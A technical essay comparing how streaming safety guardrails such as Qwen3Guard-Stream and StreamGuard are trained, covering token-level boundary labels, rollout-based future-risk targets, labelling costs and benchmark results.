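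When sampling and the judge disagree, Zhang and colleagues discard the solution, while Qwen3Guard keeps the response and moves on to a later token. In the poaching example, sampling alone puts the boundary at "However," and the judge alone puts it at the first instruction, so Zhang and colleagues' rule would discard the response. The finding that filtered data are as good as a larger set of judge labels doesn't directly apply to Qwen3Guard, because it doesn't filter.

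The thresholds are more alike. Zhang and colleagues got the best results when they counted a step as wrong only if all eight completions failed. With eight completions, Qwen3Guard's 85% threshold would require at least seven to be harmful.

### What the rollouts add

The boundary is where the text so far becomes unsafe, which the judge already checks. Because both tests have to flag the prefix, the rollouts can move the judge's boundary later or remove it, but they cannot move it earlier.

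The rollouts should not change anything at a genuine onset. Once a response contains a harmful instruction, every completed text contains it too, regardless of what the sampling models add. An accurate classifier will classify nearly all of these texts as unsafe, so the prefix will easily reach 85%. Mathematics is different because a model can make a mistake and still recover the correct answer. The rollouts matter only if the judge flags a prefix whose completed versions Qwen3Guard-Gen often classifies as safe.

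Some of these cases will be errors by the judge, which has more chances to make one when it checks every token instead of every sentence. If the judge errs independently on 1% of safe prefixes and there are 60 safe tokens before the onset, the judge alone would place the boundary too early 45% of the time. If only the last ten of those prefixes reach the 85% threshold, the figure falls to about 10%. The benefit of the threshold is probably smaller in practice, because the errors are unlikely to be independent.

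The rollouts can also help with text that later sentences would make acceptable, such as the quotation from a propaganda leaflet. If the sampling models usually go on to explain and criticise the leaflet, fewer than 85% of the completed texts will be harmful, and the boundary will not fall on the quotation even if the judge labels the quotation unsafe.

The Qwen team also justifies rollouts by arguing that earlier token-level guardrails relied on approximate labels, such as sentence labels copied to tokens, and that sampling gives more accurate labels for unfinished sentences. Rollouts let Qwen3Guard-Gen read finished text, which it was built to do. But the judge still has to rate fragments, and when it rates one safe, that verdict decides the label.

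The two tests are not fully independent. The team labelled the training data for Qwen3Guard-Gen by combining the votes of several Qwen models. One of these was Qwen3-235B-A22B, the judge in the second test, so its votes helped train the classifier used in the first. If the judge regularly misses some kind of harm or flags a harmless subject as unsafe, both tests may give the same wrong result.

It is hard to say how much the rollouts improve the labels, because the team did not report removing either test, relabeling the data and retraining the guardrail. They did run such ablations for the controversial class and for a step that cleans up noisy labels. The closest available evidence comes from mathematics, where Zhang and colleagues found that judge labels alone did about as well as judge labels combined with rollouts.

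The report also omits the number of rollouts and the names of the sampling models. The number matters because the procedure looks for the first flagged token, so a chance result at a single token can put the label too early. Suppose that 70% of all possible continuations are harmful at each of ten successive tokens, well below the 85% threshold. With four independent rollouts per token, all four must be harmful to reach the threshold, and the chance that at least one of the ten tokens does so is 94%. With ten rollouts per token the chance is 80%, and with 100 it is below 1%. If the team used only a few rollouts, many prefixes would wrongly pass the first test, and the labels would depend almost entirely on the judge.

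The team doesn't explain what it did with unsafe responses in which the two tests never flag the same prefix. It could have dropped them or marked every token as safe. Marking them as safe would teach the guardrail to pass harmful text.

Errors from this procedure can also reach other guardrails such as *FreoStream*, which uses token labels from Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B for part of its training data. According to *SCAN* (2025), a paper on process reward models, labels from a judge transfer a large model's ability to detect errors to a smaller one. If the rollouts add little, Qwen3Guard-Stream is mainly learning to imitate a much larger judge.

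### Training on the labels

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a Qwen3 language model with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters and two classification heads, which are small sets of layers added on top. One head rates the user's prompt and the other rates the response. Each head takes the model's internal representation of the current token and produces one set of probabilities for the risk levels safe, controversial and unsafe, and another for categories of harm such as violence or self-harm. The model doesn't need to reprocess the earlier text when a new token arrives.

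The prompt head is trained only at the end of the prompt, when the whole text is available. The response head is trained at every token. For a response of *T* tokens, its loss is

*L* = (1/*T*) · Σₜ ( *L*_risk(*t*) + *L*_category(*t*) ).

Each part is a cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the correct label. The category part does not apply to tokens labelled safe.

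In the poaching example, the label at "However," is safe. The risk loss there is 1.20 if the head gives "safe" a probability of 0.3, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9. Training therefore pushes the head to rate this prefix as safe, although nine of its ten rollouts were harmful. The share of harmful rollouts helps to place the boundary, but the head is not trained to predict that share.

The average gives each token the same weight, so small errors in the boundary have little effect on training. Placing the boundary of a 300-token response ten tokens too early changes only 3% of the labels. For the same reason, the head is penalized only slightly for missing the exact position. If the true boundary is at token 21, a head that flags the response from the first token is wrong on only 20 of the 300 tokens. Safe responses discourage early flags, because every flag in them is an error. Still, the equal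 weighting may be one reason why Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to stop too early on the hand-marked responses in *NExT-Guard*. The rollout test is unlikely to be the cause, since it can only move the judge's boundary later.

### The controversial class

Few of the Qwen team's training examples carried the controversial label. To find more, the team split its data into two halves and trained two classifiers on each half, using a different proportion of safe to unsafe examples for each classifier. One classifier in each pair tended to call borderline cases unsafe and the other safe. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and the team labelled a case controversial when the two disagreed. The controversial class therefore consists largely of cases near a classifier's boundary between safe and unsafe, which are not necessarily the cases on which operators' policies differ.

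Qwen3Guard treats controversial content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. Strict mode is the default in any-guardrail, a software library from Mozilla.ai, according to the library's page on *Qwen3Guard-Stream*. Which mode scores higher depends on the benchmark's policy. On prompts from the Aegis benchmark, the 8B streaming version has an F1 of 85.7 in strict mode and 75.5 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which has a more permissive policy, it has an F1 of 74.0 in strict mode and 80.3 in loose mode.

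The boundary labels don't fully support this choice, because each response has only one boundary and one label after it. The judge can answer only "safe" or "unsafe", so it can't mark a passage as controversial. Suppose a response is controversial from token 50 and clearly unsafe from token 150. A strict operator would want to stop it at token 50 and a loose one at token 150. If the judge flags the prefix at token 50, everything from there on is labelled unsafe, and loose mode is trained to stop too early. If the judge first flags it at token 150, the controversial passage is labelled safe, and strict mode is trained to stop too late.

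### How well the guardrail classifies responses

The Qwen team compared the streaming version with Qwen3Guard-Gen, which classifies the full response. The team counted a response as flagged once the streaming version rated two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial. The table gives average F1 on responses, with the full-response version first.

| Benchmarks | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0 → 79.2 | 83.7 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 81.1 |
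| Chinese | 84.9 → 81.9 | 87.3 → 84.9 | 87.1 → 85.0 |
| Multilingual | 74.2 → 70.6 | 78.1 → 75.5 | 77.6 → 75.8 |

The team describes the average drop as around two points, which is about right for prompts and responses together. The nine response drops in the table average 2.6 points, and these are the relevant figures here because the prompt head does not use boundary labels.

These averages use the better of strict and loose mode for each benchmark, but an operator has to choose a mode in advance. *PGuard* (2026), a paper on a newer guardrail from Alibaba, tests both 8B versions in strict mode throughout. Across eight sets of responses, average F1 was 86.6 for the full-response version and 83.0 for the streaming one. Most of the gap came from two sets, including Qwen's own test set, where the full-response version scored 92.4 and the streaming version 80.3. The streaming version scored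 six points higher on XSTest, which contains harmless answers that resemble harmful ones.

The Qwen team attributes the drop to the streaming version's partial view of the response and its simpler classification head. Noise in the boundary labels could also contribute. The two versions differ in all three respects, so comparing them cannot separate these causes. The scores also don't show whether the boundaries are in the right place. A flag anywhere in a harmful response counts as correct, as with the word labels in FineHarm, so a guardrail trained on badly placed boundaries might score just as well.

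Choosing the better mode for each benchmark also hides a weakness in loose mode. The team built a set of 4,038 Chinese responses on politically sensitive topics, half of them harmful. In strict mode, the 8B streaming version scores 90.9 on this set, slightly above the full-response version's 90.4. In loose mode, it scores 70.5 against the full-response version's 85.3, and the two smaller versions lose even more. The streaming guardrail most likely labels many of the harmful responses controversial instead of unsafe, and loose mode lets those through.

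## What boundary labels cost

Critics often object to the cost of boundary labels. Kavumba and colleagues call exact boundary supervision "expensive to construct", the *SingProbe Technical Report* refers to "substantial annotation cost", and *NExT-Guard* calls token-level annotation "prohibitively expensive". All three papers propose a method that avoids these labels, and none gives a figure. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, whose team made such labels, doesn't give their cost either. The cost can still be estimated from the labeling procedure.

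### The bill for one response

Take a response of *T* tokens and suppose that language models write *k* rollouts from every prefix. If each completed text ends up as long as the original response, a rollout from the prefix *p*ₜ adds *T* − *t* tokens. The total is

generated tokens = *k* · Σₜ (*T* − *t*) = *T* · *k* · (*T* − 1)/2,

which is the number of positions, times the rollouts per position, times the average remaining length. A classifier then has to check each completed text, which adds *T* · *k* classifications.

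Since the Qwen team's number of rollouts is unknown, the example here uses StreamGuard's. Four models each write four continuations, so *k* is 16. A response of 400 tokens then needs:

- 400 × 16 = 6,400 rollouts;
- 6,400 × 199.5 tokens, or about 1.28 million generated tokens;
- 6,400 classifications, in which the classifier reads about 2.6 million tokens of response text.

The models write about 3,200 tokens for every token in the response. The actual number will be lower if many rollouts end in a short refusal, and higher if rollouts run long. Response length matters most, because the total number of generated tokens grows with its square. A response of 800 tokens needs 5.1 million tokens, and a reasoning trace of 4,000 tokens needs 128 million.

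Judging the growing prefix after each sentence is very cheap compared with running rollouts. If the 400 tokens form 20 sentences, the judge makes at most 20 calls. It reads about 4,200 tokens of response text in total, plus the prompt and the policy each time, and writes 20 short verdicts. Most of the expense therefore comes from the rollouts, and a team can make boundary labels without them.

### From tokens to GPU hours

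Kavumba and colleagues measured how fast two of their four sampling models generate text on Nvidia H100 GPUs. Llama 3 8B took 9.8 milliseconds per token on one GPU, and Llama 3 70B took 99.2 milliseconds per token on two. The other two models, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, are about the same size, so the estimate below assumes they run at the same speeds. Each model generates a quarter of the 1.28 million tokens.

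| Models | Time per model | GPUs per model | GPU hours for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 hours | 1 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B | 8.8 hours | 2 | 35.2 |

The rollouts for one response would take about 37 GPU hours, or $37 if a GPU rents for $1 an hour. This is an upper limit, because it uses speeds for a model that writes one text at a time with ordinary software. Anyone labelling a dataset would run many rollouts in parallel. If 64 could run at once without slowing each other down, each response would take about 0.6 GPU hours, and the 12,837 harmful responses in FineHarm would take roughly 7,400 GPU hours.

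The two large models account for 95% of this cost. Using Llama 3 8B for all 16 rollouts would cut it by a factor of ten. When StreamGuard was trained on rollouts from that model alone, its average F1 on responses fell from 81.9 to 80.9. Many teams would accept that drop for the savings.

The best measured figures come from mathematics. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* describes EpicPRM, a system that labels the steps of worked solutions. Building its dataset of 50,000 labelled steps took about 260 hours on four A100 GPUs, or about 75 GPU seconds per step. The sampling models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the team already used several of the compute-saving methods described below.

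### Cheaper ways to get the same labels

The Qwen team runs no rollouts for safe responses, which don't need them. Skipping these would cut the cost by about half on a dataset like FineHarm, and by nearly all on the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, where harmful responses are rare. Kavumba and colleagues save less with their future-risk targets because they run rollouts for every response to an unsafe prompt, even if the response is safe.

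Sampling can also stop at the first boundary, because all later tokens take the label of the whole response. If the boundary is at token 100 of 400, only a quarter of the positions need rollouts. These rollouts still generate 44% of the tokens that sampling from every position would, because the earliest rollouts are the longest. The saving is larger when the harm starts earlier, and a boundary at token 20 lowers the share to about 10%.

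Running the Qwen team's two tests in the opposite order, with the judge before the rollouts, would save more. The result is the same because both tests have to flag the boundary token, and every prefix that the judge finds safe can skip the rollouts. In the example, an accurate judge would need 100 calls, and the models would write rollouts only at token 100. The judge is larger than any of StreamGuard's samplers, but it only has to read a prefix and give a verdict, while the samplers would have to write 16 continuations of several hundred tokens.

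The rollouts at a single position can stop early too. With 16 rollouts, a prefix needs at least 14 harmful ones to reach the Qwen team's 85% threshold, so it fails once three are safe. If only 20% of the possible continuations are harmful, the third safe one comes after about four rollouts on average, and the other twelve are unnecessary.

The next table compares the options for the same response, with 16 rollouts at each position and the boundary at token 100.

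| Where the models write rollouts | Positions | Rollouts | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 400 | 6,400 | 1,277,000 |
| Every token up to the boundary | 100 | 1,600 | 559,000 |
| Every eighth token | 50 | 800 | 162,000 |
| The end of every sentence | 20 | 320 | 61,000 |
| Positions chosen by bisection | 8 | 128 | 38,000 |
| Only where the judge has flagged the prefix | 1 | 16 | 5,000 |

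The methods in the second and last rows give the same boundary as the first, apart from chance differences in the sampling. Sampling at every eighth token or at the end of each sentence gives a less precise boundary. Bisection gives the same boundary as the first row only if an assumption about the labels holds.

### Labelling fewer positions

Kavumba and colleagues tested how many token positions need a target when training a guardrail. They describe each schedule as a dense prefix followed by a strided tail, written as "D64 S4", for example. They don't define the letters, but this presumably means that each of the first 64 tokens gets a target, and then every fourth token does. D1 S8 would mean the first token and every eighth one after it. Their reference schedule is D64 S{1,2}, so it already skips some tokens in part of the data.

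| Schedule | Positions in 400 tokens | F1 on responses | Unsafe responses missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D64 S{1,2} (reference) | 232 to 400 | 81.9 | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| D64 S4 | 148 | 82.0 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| D16 S8 | 64 | 82.0 | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| D1 S4 | 100 | 81.1 | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| D1 S8 | 50 | 81.9 | 4.6% | 4.6% |

The sparsest schedule did as well as the reference with between an eighth and a fifth of the positions. The false alarm rates come only from XSTest's deliberately difficult safe responses, so the rate in ordinary use may be quite different. Small differences in the table probably mean little. D1 S4 labeled twice as many tokens as D1 S8 but did worse, which is hard to explain except by chance. The reference figures are averages over three training runs, but the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs for the sparser schedules.

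The experiment used future-risk targets, so applying its result to boundary labels is an inference. Leaving out a future-risk target only gives the guardrail one fewer example, whereas leaving out a boundary label can hide exactly where the response becomes unsafe. If the procedure tests every eighth token, finds token 97 safe and flags token 105, the boundary could be anywhere from 98 to 105. It can still label everything up to 97 as safe and everything from 105 onward as unsafe, and training can skip the seven tokens in between. These are less than 2% of a 400-token response, so skipping them probably does little harm for boundary labels as well.

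### Bisection

A binary search can find the boundary without testing every position. It first tests the prefix that ends at the middle of the response. If that prefix is unsafe, the boundary is there or earlier; otherwise, it is later. Each test halves the remaining range, so a 400-token response needs at most nine tests.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, used bisection to find the first mistake in a solution. For *M* steps and *k* rollouts per test, the number of rollouts grows with *k* log *M* instead of *kM*. With the same computing budget, their system produced 15 million labelled examples, compared with 200,000 from testing every step. Bisection can explain only a small part of this 75-fold gain, because the team aimed to divide each solution into 16 pieces, which takes four tests instead of 16. Most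 of the rest probably came from reusing saved rollouts as new solutions to search.

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the same search to build a set of 773,000 annotations. About 180,000 correct solutions in that set needed no search because all their steps count as correct.

The EpicPRM team measured the saving directly by searching the same 800 wrong solutions in three ways:

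| Search | Steps tested | Rollouts | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order, up to the first mistake | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Bisection | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| Adaptive bisection | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

Bisection saved only 45% of the tokens because the solutions had about ten steps each. The saving should be much larger with 400 tokens to search. The adaptive version starts earlier in the solution when a problem is hard, since models tend to go wrong sooner on hard problems. It also samples fewer rollouts when a problem is easy. It tested almost as many steps as ordinary bisection, so nearly all of its extra saving came from sampling fewer rollouts. A search through an unsafe response could also start near the beginning, where most of the harm in existing datasets appears.

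Bisection works only if the judge's verdict changes once, from safe to unsafe, as the response gets longer. Suppose a response gives a harmful instruction at token 100, then so much safety advice that the judge labels every prefix ending at tokens 180 to 299 as safe. At token 300 it gives another harmful instruction. Checking the prefixes in order finds the first harmful instruction at token 100. Bisection tests the prefix ending at token 200, finds it safe, discards the first half of the response and ends at token 300. The training labels then mark the first harmful instruction as safe.

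The same flaw can occasionally help. Suppose the judge objects to a quotation at token 100 but accepts it once the response has explained it. A sequential search puts the boundary at the quotation, while bisection may skip it and find real harm later in the response. But this depends on which points bisection happens to test, so it isn't reliable.

The judge's errors also affect the two searches differently. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of safe prefixes, independently of one another, and the true boundary is at token 100. A search in order tests 99 safe prefixes first and has a 63% chance of stopping too early. Bisection tests only six safe prefixes, so its chance is 6%. Missing an unsafe prefix does more harm in bisection than in a search in order, though. If the judge wrongly passes the prefix at token 200, bisection never searches the first half again and places the boundary at least 101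 tokens late.

Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming "no false positives or negatives". A team labelling responses could instead have a judge rate every sentence-level prefix in a few hundred unsafe responses, at 20 calls per response, and count the responses in which the verdict switches from unsafe back to safe. If many do, judging the sentences in order is the better choice, and 20 calls per response already costs little.

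### Changing the tokenizer or the policy

Language models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Kavumba and colleagues object that a boundary label stored as a token number applies to only one tokenizer. They say their own targets have the advantage of working across tokenizers. They made these targets with Llama's tokenizer and reused them for Gemma and Qwen models by attaching each target to the decoded text of its prefix.

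The same trick should work for boundary labels, and it needs a short conversion program and no new rollouts. If the boundary token ends at the 812th character of a response, the boundary under another tokenizer is the first token that reaches that character. That token may extend a few characters past the original boundary, but the error is less than one token. Kavumba and colleagues tested transfer only for their own targets, so they haven't shown that the problem is serious for boundary labels.

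Changing the safety policy costs more. *NExT-Guard* argues that any such change requires new annotation and training. This is only partly true of the rollouts, because their text doesn't depend on the policy. A team that has saved its rollouts can classify them again without repeating the most expensive step, generating them. A stricter policy can only move a boundary earlier, so in responses already labeled unsafe, the judge has to reread only the part before the old boundary. It also has to reread the responses labeled safe, since some may now be unsafe.

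Other methods also require much of this work. A guardrail trained on whole-response labels needs new labels when the policy changes. Even *NExT-Guard*, which trains nothing, selects the signals it monitors by comparing safe and unsafe examples, and someone has to decide which examples are unsafe under the new policy. But it needs only one label per example and no retraining.

### Errors and expert time

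Labels made with few model calls also carry over the mistakes of the models that made them. Kavumba and colleagues criticize boundary labels for depending on a particular set of sampling models and judges. StreamGuard's targets have much the same weakness, since its team scored the rollouts with Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode. A second or third judge would catch some of the errors. With three judges, the sentence method needs at most 60 calls per response, still far fewer than 6,400 classifications. But judges can miss the same errors, so people need to check at least a sample of the labels. Even that takes effort, and the Ant Group team's hand-checked samples are few compared with the 2,428 in the larger version of its benchmark.

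Of the expenses of labelling, people's time falls least as computing gets cheaper. *NExT-Guard* says that labelling tokens on a large scale is particularly impractical in law and medicine, where the line between safe and unsafe is subtle. It gives no hours or wages, but a rough calculation supports the point. If a doctor needs five minutes to read a response and mark the first unsafe sentence, 10,000 responses take 833 hours. A test set of 800 responses is far more realistic, at 67 hours.

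Disagreement between doctors raises the cost further. Having two doctors read each response doubles the hours, and if the team drops the 20% of responses on which they disagree, each remaining label takes two and a half readings instead of one. At five minutes per reading, 10,000 usable labels would take about 2,080 hours. The team would also be discarding the difficult cases, which cost the most to label.

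Whether expert labels are worth the cost depends on what the guardrail has to do. The EpicPRM paper compares two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one trained on the paper's 50,000 automatic labels and the other on 800,000 human labels. When choosing the best of 128 solutions, the version trained on automatic labels did slightly better for two of the three models that wrote the solutions. When finding the first mistake in a solution, the version trained on human labels did better, with an average F1 of 41.1 against 35.5. The human set was 16 times larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate label quality. Still, the automatic labels did worse on the task that is closer to finding a boundary.

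## Predicting future harm instead of finding the boundary

StreamGuard, from the Japanese company SB Intuitions, estimates at every token how harmful the finished response is likely to be. It needs no boundary, and it can stop a response that is likely to become harmful before it does.

### From rollouts to a target

The number to be predicted is the value *V*(*x*, *p*ₜ), the average harm score *O* of the completed response over its likely continuations. Nobody can calculate this average exactly, because a model could continue almost any prefix in a vast number of ways. Kavumba and colleagues estimate it from *k* rollouts, *r*₁ to *r*ₖ:

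estimate of *V* = (1/*k*) · Σⱼ *O*(*x*, *p*ₜ + *r*ⱼ).

Here *k* is 16, with four rollouts from each of four models. StreamGuard trains directly on the average. The Qwen team calculates nearly the same average for its boundary labels, but converts it to a yes or no using an 85% threshold and lets a judge overrule the result.

Training on fractions requires a loss that accepts them, and cross-entropy does. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a separate guardrail with the same kind of target. If *v* is the target and *q* the guardrail's prediction, their loss is

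*L* = −[ *v* · log *q* + (1 − *v*) · log(1 − *q*) ].

For a target of 0.9, the loss is 0.33 at a prediction of 0.9, 0.47 at 0.99 and 1.12 at 0.3. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the target, so a prediction above the target also increases it.

The invented rollouts for the poaching response give these targets:

| Response so far | Harmful rollouts | Future-risk target | Boundary label |
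|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching is illegal and damaging to local communities. | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| … However, | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0 |
| … here is a step-by-step guide | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| … [first harmful instruction] | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 1 |

By default, StreamGuard treats a prefix as unsafe when its prediction exceeds 0.5, and it stops the response when this happens at two tokens in a row. If it predicted these targets perfectly, it would stop at about "However," while a perfect boundary detector would stop at the first instruction.

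Sixteen rollouts give a rough estimate. If the rollouts are independent and half of all continuations are harmful, the standard error is √(0.5 · 0.5 / 16), or 0.125. Huang and colleagues compared estimates from 16 rollouts with estimates from 128 and found that 3.6% of prefixes switched between safe and unsafe. This noise matters less for predicting future harm than for finding the boundary, because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out over a large training set, whereas a search for the first flagged token selects overestimates.

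StreamGuard describes its method as working without exact boundary labels. That is true, but it saves only the judge's calls. The method still needs the rollouts, which take most of the compute. It also can't use the boundary-labelling shortcut that takes the least compute, which is to sample rollouts only where the judge flags the response. In the earlier example of a 400-token response, future-risk targets at every eighth token need 50 times as many rollouts as that shortcut.

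### Results against Qwen3Guard-Stream

Kavumba and colleagues compare StreamGuard mainly with Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode. The timing figures in the table come from the Qwen team's set of unsafe responses, in which people marked the sentence where each response becomes unsafe. A stop counts as on time if it comes at or before the end of that sentence, so even a stop at the first word of the response counts. The false-alarm figures come from the safe responses in XSTest.

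| | StreamGuard 8B (Llama 3) | Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | StreamGuard 0.6B (Qwen3) | Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on responses | 81.9 | 80.4 | 79.4 | 78.8 |
| Stopped on time | 92.6% | 89.9% | 92.3% | 88.3% |
| Stopped late | 2.5% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Missed | 4.9% | 7.9% | 4.7% | 9.6% |
| False alarms | 4.5% | 4.6% | 7.2% | 7.1% |

At 8B, StreamGuard misses about 24 fewer of the 813 responses, with nearly the same false alarm rate. Its on-time rate varied by about 0.2 points across three training runs, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the difference.

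The two 8B guardrails are built on different language models, which could account for some of the difference. The 0.6B pair is a better test because both are built on Qwen3. In that pair, StreamGuard has half as many misses, and the false alarm rate again hardly changes. The training data still differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training target.

More than half of the gain in average F1 for the 8B models comes from one of the six benchmarks, SafeRLHF (69.2 against 64.6). On HarmBench, Qwen3Guard-Stream scores higher, at 85.0 to 83.3.

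StreamGuard also checks prompts. Its average F1 on prompts is higher than Qwen3Guard-Stream's at 8B (88.2 vs. 86.7) but lower at 0.6B (82.3 vs. 84.7).

### Moving the targets to other models

Kavumba and colleagues also trained Gemma and Qwen models on the targets they had made with Llama's tokenizer:

| Guardrail | F1 on prompts | F1 on responses | On time | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
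| Llama 3 1B (original tokenizer) | 86.4 | 80.2 | 92.9% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.1 | 81.3 | 92.3% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 0.3B | 79.9 | 75.3 | 91.3% | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85.8 | 80.1 | 92.3% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 82.3 | 79.4 | 92.3% | 4.7% | 7.2% |

Gemma 3 1B does better on responses than the Llama model for which the targets were made, so the change of tokenizer can't have done much harm. Measuring that harm would require a second Gemma guardrail trained on targets made with Gemma's own tokenizer, but the team compares the transferred models only with Llama. The timing figures are incomplete without the false alarm rate. For example, the smallest model stops 91.3% of unsafe responses on time, but it also stops more than one in nine of XSTest's safe responses.

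### Averaging, or taking the worst case

A team doesn't have to average the 16 scores. Kavumba and colleagues also trained guardrails on the highest, the lowest and the median score for each prefix:

| Target | F1 on responses | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 79.0 | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Mean | 81.9 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Median | 81.2 | 90.1% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
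| Lowest score | 80.9 | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

If the target is the highest score among the rollouts, a single harmful rollout makes it 1. In the poaching example, even the opening condemnation would get a 1, because two of its ten rollouts turned harmful. Sampling more rollouts also makes the rule stricter. If 5% of continuations are harmful, the chance that at least one of 16 independent rollouts is harmful is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

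Using the lowest score has the opposite effect, because one harmless rollout brings the target down to 0. The target would be 0 at "However," and would rise to 1 only at the offer of a guide, where every rollout is harmful. This is close to a boundary label made from rollouts alone, with a threshold of 100% and no judge.

Switching from the lowest score to the mean raises on-time stops by ten points and false alarms by 0.4 points. Switching from the mean to the highest score raises on-time stops by another 2.5 points and false alarms by another 2.3. An operator who cares mostly about harm might still accept the second trade, but the first is far better. False alarms may rise so little in the first switch partly because the team ran rollouts only for unsafe prompts. If responses to safe prompts simply count as safe, their targets are 0 whichever rule the team uses.

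### Which models write the rollouts

The source of the rollouts matters more than the modest changes in F1 suggest:

| Rollouts from | F1 on responses | On time | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, 16 rollouts | 81.9 | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Two models, 32 rollouts | 81.1 | 90.3% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3 8B only | 80.9 | 93.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B only | 80.4 | 85.9% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

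The two-model mixture did worse than the four-model mixture despite having twice as many rollouts, so variety among the models probably helps more than extra samples.

The last row considerably weakens the case for forecasting. With rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B alone, StreamGuard has the same F1 as Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, misses almost as many responses (7.8% against 7.9%) and has an on-time stop rate four points lower. The two versions that use rollouts from a single model differ by 7.9 points, nearly three times StreamGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream. Predicting future harm therefore doesn't guarantee earlier stops. The sampling models also have to write harmful continuations often enough, and Llama 3 8B probably does so more often than Qwen2.5 7B.

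### Is it right to stop text that is still harmless?

The main objection to StreamGuard is that rollouts may "overestimate the risk of certain tokens", as the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* puts it. The Qwen team added a judge to correct this, but StreamGuard has none. In the poaching example, a user would see a condemnation of poaching and the word "However," before the response stopped, even though one in ten of those responses would have stayed harmless.

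Research on mathematical reasoning also gives reason for caution here. Zhang and colleagues found that rollout labels were weak at locating mistakes and that yes-or-no labels worked substantially better than fractions in their filtered data. But a process reward model has to detect whether the current step is wrong, while a chatbot operator wants to keep harmful text away from the user, so harm later in the response matters too.

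Kavumba and colleagues argue for stopping early because of this difference. A boundary detector can flag a response only once harmful text exists, and without a buffer the user may already have seen it. A forecast can come sooner, and an accurate one should never come later than a genuine boundary, because the value is close to 1 from there on. Forecasting can also prevent some premature stops, since a quotation from a propaganda leaflet gets a low value if most continuations criticise it.

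An accurate forecaster would also stop only a limited number of harmless responses. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's responses turn harmful, and a guardrail computes the exact risk at every token and stops a response when the risk reaches 0.5. At least half of the responses it stops would have turned harmful. Since only 2% of all responses turn harmful, the guardrail wrongly stops at most another 2%.

Real guardrails are less accurate, and the published results give little evidence of how often StreamGuard stops a response that would have stayed harmless. XSTest contains harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, rather than responses that seem about to turn harmful and then don't. The timing test contains only unsafe responses, so it can't measure this either. Guardrails that don't forecast can also stop early. *NExT-Guard* found that Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM stopped before the first marked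 token.

Huang and colleagues tested whether guardrails could predict harm from only the first ten tokens of a response, when most responses contain little or nothing harmful. On one set of harmful prompts disguised by six attack methods, 54% of the attacks succeeded without a guardrail and 0.8% with ProbGuard. But a guardrail that stopped every response after ten tokens, harmless or not, would have cut this to 0%. *ProbGuard* doesn't give a false alarm rate for this test, so the result doesn't show whether stopping so early is worthwhile.

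*ForeSight* (2026), which also predicts from a short prefix whether the complete reply will be harmful, includes an ordinary language model as a baseline. That model is instructed to prefer "safe" when a prefix is too short or ambiguous, unless the prefix already signals concrete harm. An operator could adopt a similar rule, or could react to a high forecast by holding text back for a few sentences instead of ending the response. The user would wait a little longer, but a response that turned out to be harmless could continue. Stopping at "However," makes sense for instructions that could kill people, but it is hard to justify for a topic where a sentence or two of bad advice does little damage.

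### Whose future?

StreamGuard's targets reflect how often four particular models would continue a prefix harmfully, and the guarded chatbot may not be one of them. If two of the models continued a prefix harmfully 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time, the target would be 0.5, which is wrong for all four. The error matters most for a cautious chatbot. If StreamGuard predicts 0.9 for prefixes that the chatbot would continue harmfully only 10% of the time, 90% of the stops there would be mistakes.

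*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) avoids the problem by defining value as the probability that the guarded model itself will finish the response safely. It uses a separate symbol for the value under any other model. Huang and colleagues also sample the 16 continuations from the model whose response they are judging.

Their results show how much the risk depends on the model writing the response. They tested existing guardrails using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a guardrail's scores after ten tokens and the share of sampled continuations that turned harmful. On one set of prompts, Qwen3Guard-Stream's error was 0.010 when Gemma 2 9B wrote the responses, 0.115 for Qwen3 8B and 0.192 for Llama 3 8B. The error was probably lowest for Gemma because it seldom goes on to write anything harmful, so a guardrail that finds no harm in the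 first ten tokens is nearly always right about the rest of the response too. These errors don't make Qwen3Guard-Stream a bad boundary detector, because its labels require it to score "However," as safe even if the risk of later harm is 0.9. A score of 0 would then give a squared error of 0.81.

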